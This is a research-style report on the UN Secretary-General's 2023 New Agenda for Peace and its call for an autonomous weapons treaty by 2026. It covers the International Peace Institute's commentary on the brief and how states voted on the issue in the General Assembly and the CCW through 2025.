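# The International Peace Institute and the UN's New Agenda for Peace on autonomous weapons and military AI

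## What the Secretary-General proposed in July 2023

*A New Agenda for Peace* is a policy brief that UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented on 20 July 2023. It sets out how states could act together to prevent and limit armed conflict. Most of its 37 pages concern subjects such as nuclear disarmament, peacekeeping and Security Council reform, but on two of them Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and to agree on rules for military AI. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Military AI is a wider category that includes every military use of artificial intelligence, such as software that suggests targets to an officer, sorts intelligence or plans supplies.

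The International Peace Institute (IPI) is an independent, non-profit think tank with offices facing UN headquarters in New York. It began in 1970 as the International Peace Academy, which trained military officers and diplomats for UN peacekeeping, and took its present name in 2008, according to Devex's *International Peace Institute (IPI)*. IPI ran a series of articles on the brief in its online publication, the Global Observatory.

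### Origin and status

The brief originated in a declaration on the UN's 75th anniversary, in which heads of state and government pledged to promote peace and prevent conflicts. Guterres responded with the report *Our Common Agenda*, and the President of the General Assembly held consultations on it in February and March 2022. According to UN DPPA's *A New Agenda for Peace*, a web page of the UN's political affairs department, these consultations led to an invitation to the UN system to develop a "New Agenda for Peace" with member states. The result was the ninth policy brief in a series for the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where states adopted a Pact for the Future. It was Guterres's main contribution on peace and security to the summit.

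Before the New Agenda for Peace was published, 33 states, three groups of states and ten regional and other organisations sent written views on it, and civil society groups sent nearly 100 submissions. The department's published list of contributors includes Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. IPI is not on the list, but the list is much shorter than the total, so IPI may still have contributed.

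The brief does not bind states. Guterres called it an "input" and offered the recommendations "for the consideration of Member States". A Secretary-General can propose a treaty, but states have to negotiate it, and it binds only those that join.

### The forums

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in a treaty body in Geneva and in the General Assembly in New York. The two bodies make decisions differently.

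The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its bans and limits are set out in protocols, and the parties can add new ones. Protocol IV banned blinding laser weapons before their use had become widespread, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites this in arguing for the same treatment of autonomous weapons. A new protocol would fit the convention's design, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

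The detailed work takes place in the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. It too works by consensus. It is made up of government delegations, which include legal, military and technical specialists as well as diplomats. In November 2023, four months after the brief, the parties gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, this left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In 2025 the group met for a total of ten days to go through a constantly updated draft known as the rolling text. The group could prepare the material for a treaty, but the parties would have to make a further decision, again by consensus, to open negotiations on one.

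All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, debates draft resolutions each autumn, adopts them by majority and passes them to the full Assembly for a final vote. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can vote to open treaty negotiations over a minority's objections, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed out of those talks. A majority vote can therefore lead to a treaty that the states with the weapons may ignore, whereas consensus keeps those states in the negotiations but gives each of them a veto. According to *Desarme y desmilitarización* (Acheson, 2024), a review of the brief by the director of the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, a few heavily militarised states had by then used their position to block negotiations on autonomous weapons.

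### The action on emerging technologies

Autonomous weapons and AI come under the eleventh of the United Nations brief's twelve numbered actions, which is on preventing "the weaponization of emerging domains" and promoting responsible innovation. Guterres gave several reasons for this action: armed groups and terrorists can easily get new technologies, there are doubts about accuracy, reliability, human control and biased data, and the technologies may combine with older dangers, including nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the brief, he wrote that no remedy should cut countries of the global South off from the benefits of the same technologies.

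Three of the action's five parts fall outside this report's subject. On cyberspace, Guterres asked states to declare essential public infrastructure off-limits to malicious activity and to create an independent body that would hold states to account. On outer space, he proposed developing norms through the UN's disarmament bodies and then negotiating a treaty to prevent an arms race there. On biology, he asked states to prepare better for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks and to set rules for military uses of biotechnology and human enhancement.

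The part on AI first discusses the technology's spread through civilian and military systems, its lack of transparency and the pace of innovation, then makes three recommendations.

The first recommendation was that each state "urgently" develop a national strategy on the responsible design, development and use of AI, consistent with its obligations under human rights law and international humanitarian law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain and take precautions. The strategies would cover civilian as well as military uses of AI. Guterres did not list what they should contain or propose any review of the results, so a government could satisfy this recommendation with a fairly thin document.

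The second recommendation is that states should develop "norms, rules and principles" for the design, development and use of military AI through a multilateral process, and should involve industry, academia and civil society. The part on outer space also proposes norms, rules and principles, but as a first stage before treaty negotiations. The military AI recommendation has no second stage and no deadline. It is much more modest than the clause on autonomous weapons, which calls for a legally binding instrument by a set date, but it covers far more of what armies do with AI. For example, a program that ranks targets for an officer who then decides whether to fire is not an autonomous weapon, so only the military AI recommendation applies to it.

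The third proposal is that states agree on a global framework "regulating and strengthening oversight mechanisms" for the data-driven technology, including AI, that they use in counter-terrorism. The proposal extends beyond armed conflict, since police and intelligence services fight terrorism too.

Guterres also raised the possibility of a new global body to reduce the risks of AI to peace and security. He named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO), which sets technical standards; and its panel on climate science (IPCC), which assesses research but does not regulate. He did not choose between them, and the proposed body appears in the explanatory text but not among the recommendations.

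### The clause on autonomous weapons

The brief recommends a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. People often describe this two-tier proposal as a ban, and the brief's wording encourages this. The heading mentions only "prohibiting" these weapons, and just below it Guterres called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Acheson thought the recommendation was perhaps the most ambitious and specific disarmament proposal in the brief. It is one sentence long, and nearly every part of it has been or could be disputed.

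The recommendation's only reference to a forum is its opening phrase, "building on the progress made in multilateral negotiations". In 2023 this most naturally referred to the expert group, whose members had adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019 and had since moved towards the two-tier approach. But Guterres did not write that the treaty should be a CCW protocol, or that the expert group should draft it. Elsewhere in the brief he urged more states to join the CCW, but he also complained that some disarmament institutions had been in deadlock for over two decades and asked the General Assembly to exercise its "primary role" in disarmament deliberations, so supporters of either forum can quote him. Even in May 2025, he mentioned work "within the context of" the CCW as one part of a wider effort. Guterres may have left the forum open out of tact, since naming the CCW would have meant accepting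 that any state could block the treaty, and naming the Assembly would have annoyed the states that prefer consensus. This also left states to choose a forum when time was already limited.

The Secretary-General proposed that states "conclude, by 2026" a treaty. Concluding a treaty means finishing and adopting its text. The treaty normally enters into force later, after enough states have ratified it. The date is slightly ambiguous. The Spanish version of Acheson's review gives the deadline as "antes de 2026" (before 2026), while others took it to include all of that year.

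The "legally binding instrument" could be a protocol to the CCW or a separate treaty. A political declaration would not do.

The first tier, the ban, covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", while the second, regulation, covers "all other types of autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal". Regulation would therefore extend to systems that attack only equipment, as well as to lethal systems that escape the ban. In the 2024 United Nations report summarising governments' views, several states object to the word "lethal", arguing that lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon and that the term has no basis in humanitarian law.

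The ban proposed in the United Nations brief covers weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The "and" could mean that a weapon must meet both conditions, or that either one is enough.

Grammatically, the clause most naturally describes one group of weapons with both properties, and the translations support this reading. In the UN's French text, a single "qui" governs both verbs, so the clause can hardly describe two separate groups. The UN's Spanish text repeats the pronoun ("que funcionen" and "que no puedan") but is still most easily read the same way. Guterres could also have meant the second condition as a comment on the first, that weapons without human control can never comply with the law. The "and" makes that reading awkward, though it would fit the moral language above the clause.

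Other UN texts do not settle the matter, because they do not include both conditions. A summary of the brief, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 9*, includes a ban on systems "not in compliance with international humanitarian law" but does not mention human control. In May 2025, Guterres called for a ban on machines that can take lives "without human control" but did not mention humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported a third condition from his October 2023 joint appeal with the president of the ICRC, which said the treaty should prohibit systems whose effects nobody can predict.

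The purpose of the proposed treaty also favours the "either" reading. Armies may not use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, whether or not a new treaty exists. The General Assembly reaffirmed this for autonomous weapons in resolution 80/57 of December 2025, the United Nations' *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, the ban covers only part of what is already unlawful to use. Such a ban might still help by stopping development and sales or by removing doubt, but it would be a small result for a treaty about machines that Guterres found morally repugnant. Many of the governments quoted in the United Nations report of 2024 avoided the problem by listing two groups, systems that operate completely outside human control "and those that" cannot operate within the law. The 2023 clause, as worded, requires both conditions, though Guterres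 probably wanted a broader ban.

### Three cases

The choice matters more for some weapons than for others. The test below is this report's analysis, not the UN's, and it uses simplified types of weapon.

The first example is a ship's automatic missile defence. The crew switches it on when an attack threatens. It then detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them faster than a person could, while the crew watches and can switch it off. It meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets by itself. But it operates under human oversight, and a navy can use it lawfully, since its targets are missiles and the sea around a warship is usually clear of civilians. It therefore meets neither condition for the ban and would not be banned under any reading. It would fall into the regulated tier, because the words "all other types" allow no exceptions. Several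 states want an exception, and told the United Nations that such defensive systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons at all, given their predictable algorithms and decades of use without legal controversy.

A loitering munition that seeks radars is harder to classify. Suppose it circles over an area for some hours, listens for the signals of air-defence radars and dives on the first match, and nobody can recall it after launch. It can comply with humanitarian law, because an air-defence radar is a military target and the risk to civilians may be low over open desert or a front line. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, the munition is therefore legal and subject to regulation. If one is enough, the answer depends on what "human control or oversight" means. The people who launched the munition chose the kind of target, the area and the flight time, and states count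 such limits among the elements of human control in the 2024 report. They also count the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system, which is missing here. The munition would be regulated if control before launch is enough, but banned if control must continue during flight. The brief has no definition that settles which is required.

The last is a drone that picks out people by sensor profile, such as body heat, outline and the shape of a rifle, and attacks without human approval, so no human has control at the moment of attack. The drone would be banned if meeting one condition is enough for a ban and planning before launch does not count as human control.

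If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, whether the ban covers the drone depends on the word "cannot". The case against the drone is strong. A target profile of this kind does not reliably separate a soldier from an armed farmer, or a fighter from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. In the 2024 report, states list an inability to tell combatants from civilians among the characteristics that would make such a weapon unlawful. A manufacturer would reply that the law judges a weapon by whether it has any lawful use, such as attacking a trench line at night, within a ten-minute window, with no civilians for miles. If that example holds up, the drone can be used in compliance with the law, and the narrow version of the ban does not cover the weapon most people have in mind when they talk about killer robots. The best answer to the manufacturer is that, even in that trench, the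 drone could not reliably recognize a fighter who is trying to surrender.

Several states have proposed a simpler rule, a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people directly. It would cover the drone but not the other two, and it would require no argument about the word "cannot". The 2023 clause does not include this ban. Guterres came close to it in the 2024 report. In a passage that Stop Killer Robots quotes, he called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed".

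## What the International Peace Institute published on the brief and on AI

IPI does not appear in the UN's published record of the consultations on the brief. Its documented contribution came afterwards, in the Global Observatory's series of articles. None of the known articles in that series is about autonomous weapons, although the Global Observatory had published one on the subject two years earlier and has since published several on AI.

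### The consultations

IPI's absence from the list of written submissions is only weak evidence that it did not send one. The United Nations web page names just 43 organisations, including research institutes such as the Stimson Center and the Institute for Security Studies, but more than 80 wrote in, according to the annex on consultations in the United Nations brief.

IPI could also have contributed in person, though this is a guess. UN officials consulted civil society groups, and the annex mentions informal meetings on particular topics, convened by states or non-governmental organisations that it does not name. IPI lists convening among its main activities, along with research and strategic advising, so it would have been a natural host. The drafting team also held more than a dozen consultations inside the UN system, with over 200 participants, on topics that included disarmament and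 new technologies.

IPI's access to the drafters is easier to document after the brief was published. On 8 September 2023, seven weeks after the launch, IPI's director of research, Jenna Russo, interviewed Asif Khan, a lead drafter of the brief and director of the policy and mediation division in the UN's political affairs department (Russo 2023). Khan encouraged think tanks and civil society groups to press states to include the parts of the brief they cared about in the Pact for the Future. He said the UN relied on these groups' contacts with governments to strengthen its messages. IPI could have used the series to press states on the weapons treaty, but the known pieces are about other parts of the brief.

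### What the series covered

The IPI Global Observatory describes the series as a reflection on the brief "ahead of the Summit of the Future in 2024". Besides the interview, it includes at least three articles, all from September 2023. *The New Agenda and Peace Operations*, by Arthur Boutellis, a non-resident senior adviser at IPI, covers peacekeeping and political missions. *WPS in the New Agenda for Peace*, by Phoebe Donnelly, who heads IPI's work on women, peace and security, covers gender. *“New Agenda for Peace” Outlines Reform for UN’s Fracturing Multilateral Governance*, by Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, covers the reform of UN bodies. The Observatory attributes the views in all its articles, including those by IPI staff, to their authors and not to IPI.

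None of these four pieces discusses autonomous weapons, and two of them mention new military technology only in passing. Boutellis called the brief "quite bold and aspirational" on subjects including cyberattacks, outer space and applications of AI, but found its pages on peace operations short-term by comparison, though also more pragmatic and realistic. This contrast suggests some doubt about whether states would act on the bolder parts. Boutellis did not pursue the point because the article is about whether large peacekeeping missions have a future.

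Khan made the other passing mention. None of Russo's eight questions was about weapons or AI, but when Russo asked what would happen next, Khan replied that some parts of the brief would go beyond the Pact and that states would take them up in other negotiations, such as the talks on disarmament, "including, significantly, on new technology". Khan did not name autonomous weapons or any particular forum, but the remark indicates that Khan, a lead drafter, did not expect the Summit of the Future to settle these questions. On that view, a weak passage on weapons in the Pact would not have ended the effort to get a treaty, because the work was going on elsewhere.

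Donnelly mentioned weapons once, noting that Guterres acknowledged that their effects vary with a person's gender, disability and age. Ungar mentioned disarmament only as an area where Guterres wanted the General Assembly to play a larger part.

Two more articles cover the same subject as the series. Youssef Mahmoud's *A Pact Fit for the UN's Future?*, which the IPI Global Observatory published in December 2023 under its tag for the brief, is about the Pact. It opens with the General Assembly's task of rebuilding trust in the multilateral system at a time when, Mahmoud writes, humanity "seems to be at war with itself and the environment". Its other tags are the Security Council, the summit and UN reform. Tarif, who writes on climate change and conflict, described the brief as a stark warning about how present damage will affect humanity's future safety and stability.

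None of the known articles in the series is devoted to autonomous weapons, but this count may have missed one because the site's tags are unreliable. The tag for the brief brings up only Mahmoud's article, not the four pieces from September 2023. A 2024 article on AI rules is tagged "AI" but not "technology", and a 2021 article on AI in weapons is tagged "technology" but not "AI".

The most likely reason for the gap is that IPI usually works on other subjects. Its programmes cover multilateral cooperation; peace operations and peacebuilding; women, peace and security; and climate and development. None is on disarmament. The Global Observatory's invitation to contributors lists many suitable subjects, from peacemaking to public health, but not disarmament or technology, although the list is not meant to be complete. In October 2026 the site had 212 articles under peacekeeping, 142 under women,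 peace and security, and 40 under technology. The series was divided in much the same way. Guterres gave peace operations about three pages and autonomous weapons about a third of a page, so an editor who wanted a few articles on the brief had little reason to start with weapons. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at IPI thought of the proposed treaty.

### Goals and means

Ungar's article is not about weapons, but it contains the argument in the series most relevant to them. Ungar argued that Guterres set out a clear vision for reforming the UN's institutions but did not discuss how states could achieve it.

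The main example was the Security Council. Guterres asked for "urgent progress" in the negotiations on its membership, but did not propose a new composition or endorse anyone else's. Ungar saw good reasons for this. States have disagreed about Council reform for decades, even within groups that usually vote together, and backing one model would have antagonised states whose support any reform needs. But a definite position would also have given direction to governments that could not break the deadlock by themselves. Ungar made a similar complaint about the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises the Council and the Assembly on countries recovering from conflict. Guterres wanted to formalise regional organisations' role in its work, but did not explain how.

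Sanctions were an exception, as Ungar found clear suggestions that the Council should adjust them regularly, set benchmarks for assessing them, and deal promptly with proposals to add people to the sanctions lists or remove them. A diplomat could write these suggestions into a resolution without first settling what Guterres meant.

Ungar attributed the general caution to Guterres's wish to remain balanced at a time of sharp divisions and his belief that the UN should support states' decisions, not make them. Khan gave Russo much the same explanation. When Russo pointed out that Guterres offered few ideas for making the Council more representative, Khan answered that the brief was a strategic document, that Council membership was for states to negotiate, and that details from the Secretary-General might not be useful.

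Donnelly's criticism of the passages on gender is similar but harsher. Donnelly welcomed Guterres's call for "dismantling patriarchal power structures", but it did not appear among the twelve actions and so had no recommendations attached. The recommendations on women repeated earlier UN calls for more inclusion and more money. Donnelly conceded that the brief had to be short and was addressed to governments at a strategic level, but pointed out that Guterres did not have to negotiate its text with anyone and could have asked for more. For example, he could have called on states never to send all-male delegations to peace talks, a rule that outsiders could easily check.

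Daniel Forti made a comparable point about technology in an older article, *Unpacking the UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*, which the IPI Global Observatory published in September 2018. He thought Guterres's strategy offered valuable insights but raised important questions "without clear answers", which states and international organisations would have to tackle themselves.

### Does the criticism fit the weapons proposal?

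Ungar did not apply the criticism to autonomous weapons. Doing so is this report's own inference, and the fit is only partial.

The weapons proposal has a much more definite goal than the one on the Security Council. Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument by 2026 that would ban some systems and regulate the rest. For Council reform, he gave no preferred outcome or date. He also took a side on weapons by supporting a treaty, which some governments opposed. Ungar's explanation, that Guterres wanted to stay balanced, therefore does not account for this part of the brief, except perhaps for his silence about the forum.

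The criticism does apply to the means. Guterres set a deadline for the weapons treaty but did not say where states should negotiate it, when they should start, or what they should do if a few of them blocked a decision. His proposal on outer space puts norms first and treaty talks second, but it lacks a deadline.

Other parts of the brief would not have filled the gap. Guterres asked states to reform the disarmament machinery. He named the UN's Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, but not the CCW, where the talks on autonomous weapons were taking place. He also asked for an intergovernmental process to discuss how to carry out the reforms. That process had yet to be set up and would start with discussion, so it could hardly have changed the rules of the weapons talks in time for a treaty in 2026.

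Khan's defence that states should work out the details has some force here. An expert group was already discussing autonomous weapons in July 2023, so Guterres did not have to invent a process, and dictating one might have annoyed the governments he needed. But states were also already negotiating about the Security Council, without result, and Ungar complained that the brief did not help them out of such a deadlock. Because the expert group worked by consensus, it was the main obstacle as well as the obvious place to start.

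Donnelly argued that Guterres should have begun with bold language, because states would probably weaken whatever he proposed when they negotiated the Pact. On this reasoning, the treaty and the date were worth including even if nobody knew how to achieve them, because they gave governments a text to defend and campaigners a commitment to measure governments against. The argument works best for a political document, since a treaty needs a body with the power to adopt it, however bold the opening position was.

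Ungar's criticism fits the recommendation on military AI much better. Guterres specified no forum, date or legal form for it, and he left the possible global body for AI equally open. He treated the Security Council similarly, and here it is plausible that he preferred to leave decisions to states.

### The Global Observatory's articles on AI

Only one known article in the IPI Global Observatory is about autonomous weapons, and it predates the brief. Katherine Chandler's *AI is Often Biased*, published in September 2021, is about whether governments would admit this bias when they discussed such weapons at the UN. Chandler argued that algorithms may amplify existing humanitarian violations, whereas the more common worry is that a machine will make random errors. For example, if an army trains a targeting system on records of past strikes that wrongly count many men of fighting age as combatants,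 the system will repeat the mistake faster and in more places. Its results will look consistent to officers who check them against the same records.

Guterres took up part of this concern in 2023, when he cited bias as one reason for the action on emerging technologies. But bias does not appear in the recommendations on autonomous weapons or military AI. A state could argue that humanitarian law already covers it, since a system that regularly mistakes civilians for fighters fails to distinguish between them. That argument would not settle who has to test for bias, or with what data.

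Ardra Manasi, Subadra Panchanadeswaran and Emily Sours wrote about bias in AI more generally in March 2023, four months before the brief. They argued that AI can serve the common good only if its developers remove explicit and implicit biases, including gender bias.

The later articles are mostly about who should govern AI. In April 2024 the IPI Global Observatory published Robert Muggah's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is Emerging*. Amid new efforts to regulate AI and growing awareness of the harm it could do, Muggah warned that the world was dividing over the issue. If he was right, governments would bring different ideas of responsible AI to the "multilateral process" that Guterres wanted for military AI, making it difficult even before they discussed military advantage.

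Eduardo Albrecht's *Political Machines* (March 2025) is about governments' use of AI on their own populations in policing, welfare, border control and resource allocation. Albrecht argued that these systems are changing the relationship between citizens and the state while operating "largely outside public scrutiny". The closest proposal in the brief is for stronger oversight of AI in counter-terrorism, which is a much narrower subject.

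Eleonore Fournier-Tombs's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* followed in September 2025, a month after the UN adopted a resolution to form the panel. Fournier-Tombs described the panel as the culmination of several years of work that began with the Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body in 2023. The advisory body's final recommendations included the panel and a series of global dialogues on AI. The new panel most resembles the climate science body, one of three models Guterres mentioned for a global AI body. It could tell states what AI systems can do and how they fail, but states would still have to negotiate any rules for weapons.

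The most recent of these articles, *Why the Security Council Is Unprepared for AI-Enabled Conflict*, by Augustina Șiman, Branka Panic and Thibault Camelli, appeared in the IPI Global Observatory in October 2026. It begins with a high-level briefing on AI and international security that France convened at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual high-level week. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face attended. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable AI models, and Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models.

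In 2023, Guterres had asked for industry to take part in work on military AI, and the briefing did include it. But he wanted a process that would produce rules, while a briefing only informs the Council's members and lets them state their positions. He addressed his recommendations on autonomous weapons and military AI to states in general and gave the Council no particular task on AI.

Șiman, Panic and Camelli conclude that the Council is unprepared for AI-enabled conflict, which, like military AI, covers far more than autonomous weapons. Unlike the General Assembly and the CCW's expert group, the Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members. But each of its five permanent members can veto those decisions, and all five have advanced armed forces with an interest in AI. Ungar noted in 2023 that Guterres wanted permanent members to be more accountable for their vetoes but offered no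 specific proposals for achieving this. A government that turned to the Council because consensus had failed in Geneva would face fewer states able to block a decision, but those five are among the states with the most to lose from strict rules.

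## How member states responded, 2023 to 2025

### What states asked for beforehand

Of the 33 submissions that states sent to the UN about the planned brief, 11 raised autonomous weapons or new military technology, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, published on the day of the launch. The 11 came from Austria, Belgium, China, France, Japan, Kenya, Norway, Portugal, Qatar, Russia and Switzerland. The UN web page on the consultations lists only 31 states, so it may be missing two submissions. The list does not include the United States or Israel, which both later voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

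In a December 2022 submission, which the United Nations published, Austria proposed an international framework "including legally binding provisions" so that humans remain accountable for the use of force. It cited a statement it had delivered in the First Committee two months earlier on behalf of 70 states. That more cautious statement called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" without insisting on a treaty.

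China's paper asked for stronger regulation of military AI and for governance standards "with broad consensus". On autonomous weapons, it supported only "discussion" within the UN framework, along with ethical norms for AI. The paper also called for the early conclusion of a legal instrument on arms control in outer space, so China was not avoiding treaties in general.

Some governments cared more about who would write the agenda. *Joint Inputs of the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter* insists that any new agenda "must be the result of an intergovernmental process". The brief did not come from such a process, so a state could treat the recommendations as Guterres's alone. China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the brief after its release, but this did not commit China to any of its twelve actions. Neither Austria's submission nor China's mentions the 2026 deadline.

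### The first resolution

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023 largely because the expert group in Geneva had achieved so little that spring. According to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the group's chair, a Brazilian ambassador, proposed that nobody should use such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled". Some states wanted stricter wording, the United States opposed the additions, and Russia wanted to delete the sentence. The group eventually agreed that states must not use these weapons if they cannot comply with humanitarian law. Boulanin calls this "rather tautological", since it amounts to a rule against using unlawful weapons. The group also removed the word "human" from a sentence about the need for control, and could not agree on its next mandate.

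In October 2023 Austria and other states submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, which approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour on condition that the text named the expert group as the main forum. Boulanin reads their support as an admission that the CCW should not be a "single point of failure", meaning its collapse should not end all work on the subject.

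The full UN General Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 78/241. In it, the Assembly welcomed Guterres's work on autonomous weapons under the New Agenda for Peace, stressed the need for urgent action, particularly through the expert group, and asked him to report on states' views. Governments were much more willing to welcome his work than to accept his deadline. The resolution opened a discussion in New York but left the question of a treaty for later.

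### The Secretary-General's 2024 report

Guterres received 58 submissions, some of them joint, on behalf of 73 states. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a research project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign reviewed the submissions and found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. A government can support regulation without supporting a treaty, for example through a political declaration. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States among the states that the campaign classed as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

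The summary in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) attributes opinions to "many" or "several" states without giving totals. "Many" supported the two-tier approach, "several" called for treaty negotiations, and "several" considered existing law sufficient. The summary therefore shows that the two-tier approach had wider support than any particular legal form for it, but not how large the other two groups were.

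In his conclusions, Guterres repeated the call for a treaty by 2026. He asked the CCW's parties to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible and invited other states to join the convention or take part as observers. He also encouraged the General Assembly to continue its own work, so a year after the brief he still had not chosen a forum.

Supporters of a treaty were meanwhile gathering allies outside the UN. Between early 2023 and April 2024, governments held regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Most issued communiqués calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Representatives of 144 countries then attended a conference in Vienna, according to Human Rights Watch. That is more than the number of parties to the CCW, though attending did not mean endorsing a treaty.

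### What the Pact for the Future kept

Guterres had written the brief as an input to the Pact for the Future, and UN Geneva's *A new global peace plan for ‘uniquely dangerous’ times* reports that its recommendations fed into the Pact. But states kept little of the brief's clause on autonomous weapons in the text they adopted in September 2024. They agreed to advance discussions on lethal autonomous weapons urgently through the expert group, with the aim of developing an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

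The Pact drops the New Agenda for Peace's 2026 deadline, along with its proposals to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It also leaves the legal form open again, because it repeats the wording of the expert group's 2023 mandate and adds little except a call for urgency.

The Pact is more specific than the brief only in naming a forum, the expert group, which works by consensus. This choice is unsurprising, since governments opposed to a treaty had to agree to the text. The Pact still leaves the General Assembly free to act, and Asif Khan, the drafter whom IPI interviewed, had expected states to deal with new technology in the disarmament talks anyway.

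### The New York consultations and the 2025 votes

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It arranged two days of informal consultations on Guterres's report, to be held "in full complementarity" with the expert group's work. Russia had still voted against the draft in the First Committee because the text had "an unacceptable goal for us", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Russia also voted against ten individual paragraphs and abstained on the others that the committee voted on separately.

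The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), describes them as the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had been mandated to hold at its New York headquarters. Representatives of 96 states attended and discussed matters that the Geneva talks had largely left out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups will acquire them. Guterres and the president of the ICRC both called for a treaty.

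Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told UN News in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* that agreement was emerging on the two-tier approach, but that "we are not yet negotiating", which she called a problem. Most of the states present still considered the CCW the most suitable forum for the time being.

The First Committee approved the third resolution that autumn by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The numbers against and abstaining were the same as in the committee's 2023 vote, but eight fewer states voted, and there were eight fewer votes in favour. Several states had also changed their positions, which is easier to see in the full Assembly's vote on 1 December 2025, when 164 states voted in favour, 6 voted against and 7 abstained.

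Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution. The American vote was the most important change, because the United States had supported both earlier resolutions. Israel had abstained in 2023 and 2024, and North Korea had abstained in the 2023 committee vote. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shifts partly to the change of administration in Washington and greater geopolitical tension, and partly to objections to the text itself.

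Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on the December 2025 resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) had listed Argentina as a supporter of treaty negotiations only a year earlier. India, Mali and Niger had voted against the 2023 draft in committee, but in 2025 they neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so they either supported it or did not vote.

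The resolution these states voted on was modest. It called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged further exchanges. Unlike the 2024 resolution, it did not schedule any meetings. A state could therefore vote for it whether it wanted a treaty, wanted a political declaration or simply wanted the expert group to finish its work. The 164 votes show broad concern about these weapons, but not how many states are ready to negotiate a treaty.

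In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group in Geneva, on behalf of 42 of the CCW's parties, that they were ready to negotiate an instrument within the convention, based on the group's rolling text. The 42 included France, Germany, Pakistan and Mexico, so support was not limited to one region or political bloc. However, they made up only a third of the parties, and their statement did not specify that the instrument should be legally binding.

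### Military AI

Guterres's other main request was for norms on military AI, but states had no established forum for negotiating them. They discussed the subject in the Security Council, at summits outside the UN and eventually in the General Assembly.

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, two days before the brief appeared. Britain, which held the presidency, had proposed the meeting. According to Boulanin, the discussion focused on generative AI, which produces text and images, and on its misuse for political ends, although members also raised the danger of AI in nuclear command systems. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI risks and argued that military AI belonged in the CCW. The United States convened another meeting in 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. The third was for exchanging views, and its organisers did not seek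 a decision.

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Fifty-seven of the 80 governments represented endorsed a "call to action", but India, Brazil and South Africa did not. Some delegates complained that a small group of mainly Western states had drafted the text and circulated it very late. The organisers listed a state as an endorser unless it opted out, so the total may overstate active support.

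At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 of about 90 countries signed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that urged them to adopt national strategies and safeguards. China was among the roughly 30 that did not sign. The share of participants that endorsed the outcome was no higher than in The Hague, although the organisers had planned regional consultations to make the process more inclusive. Russia was not invited to either summit. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judge that these initiatives made officials more aware of military AI but produced results too general to work as norms.

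The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the General Assembly. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly asked Guterres to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. He received submissions from 31 member states, compared with 73 for the autonomous weapons report. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments had better-developed positions on autonomous weapons.

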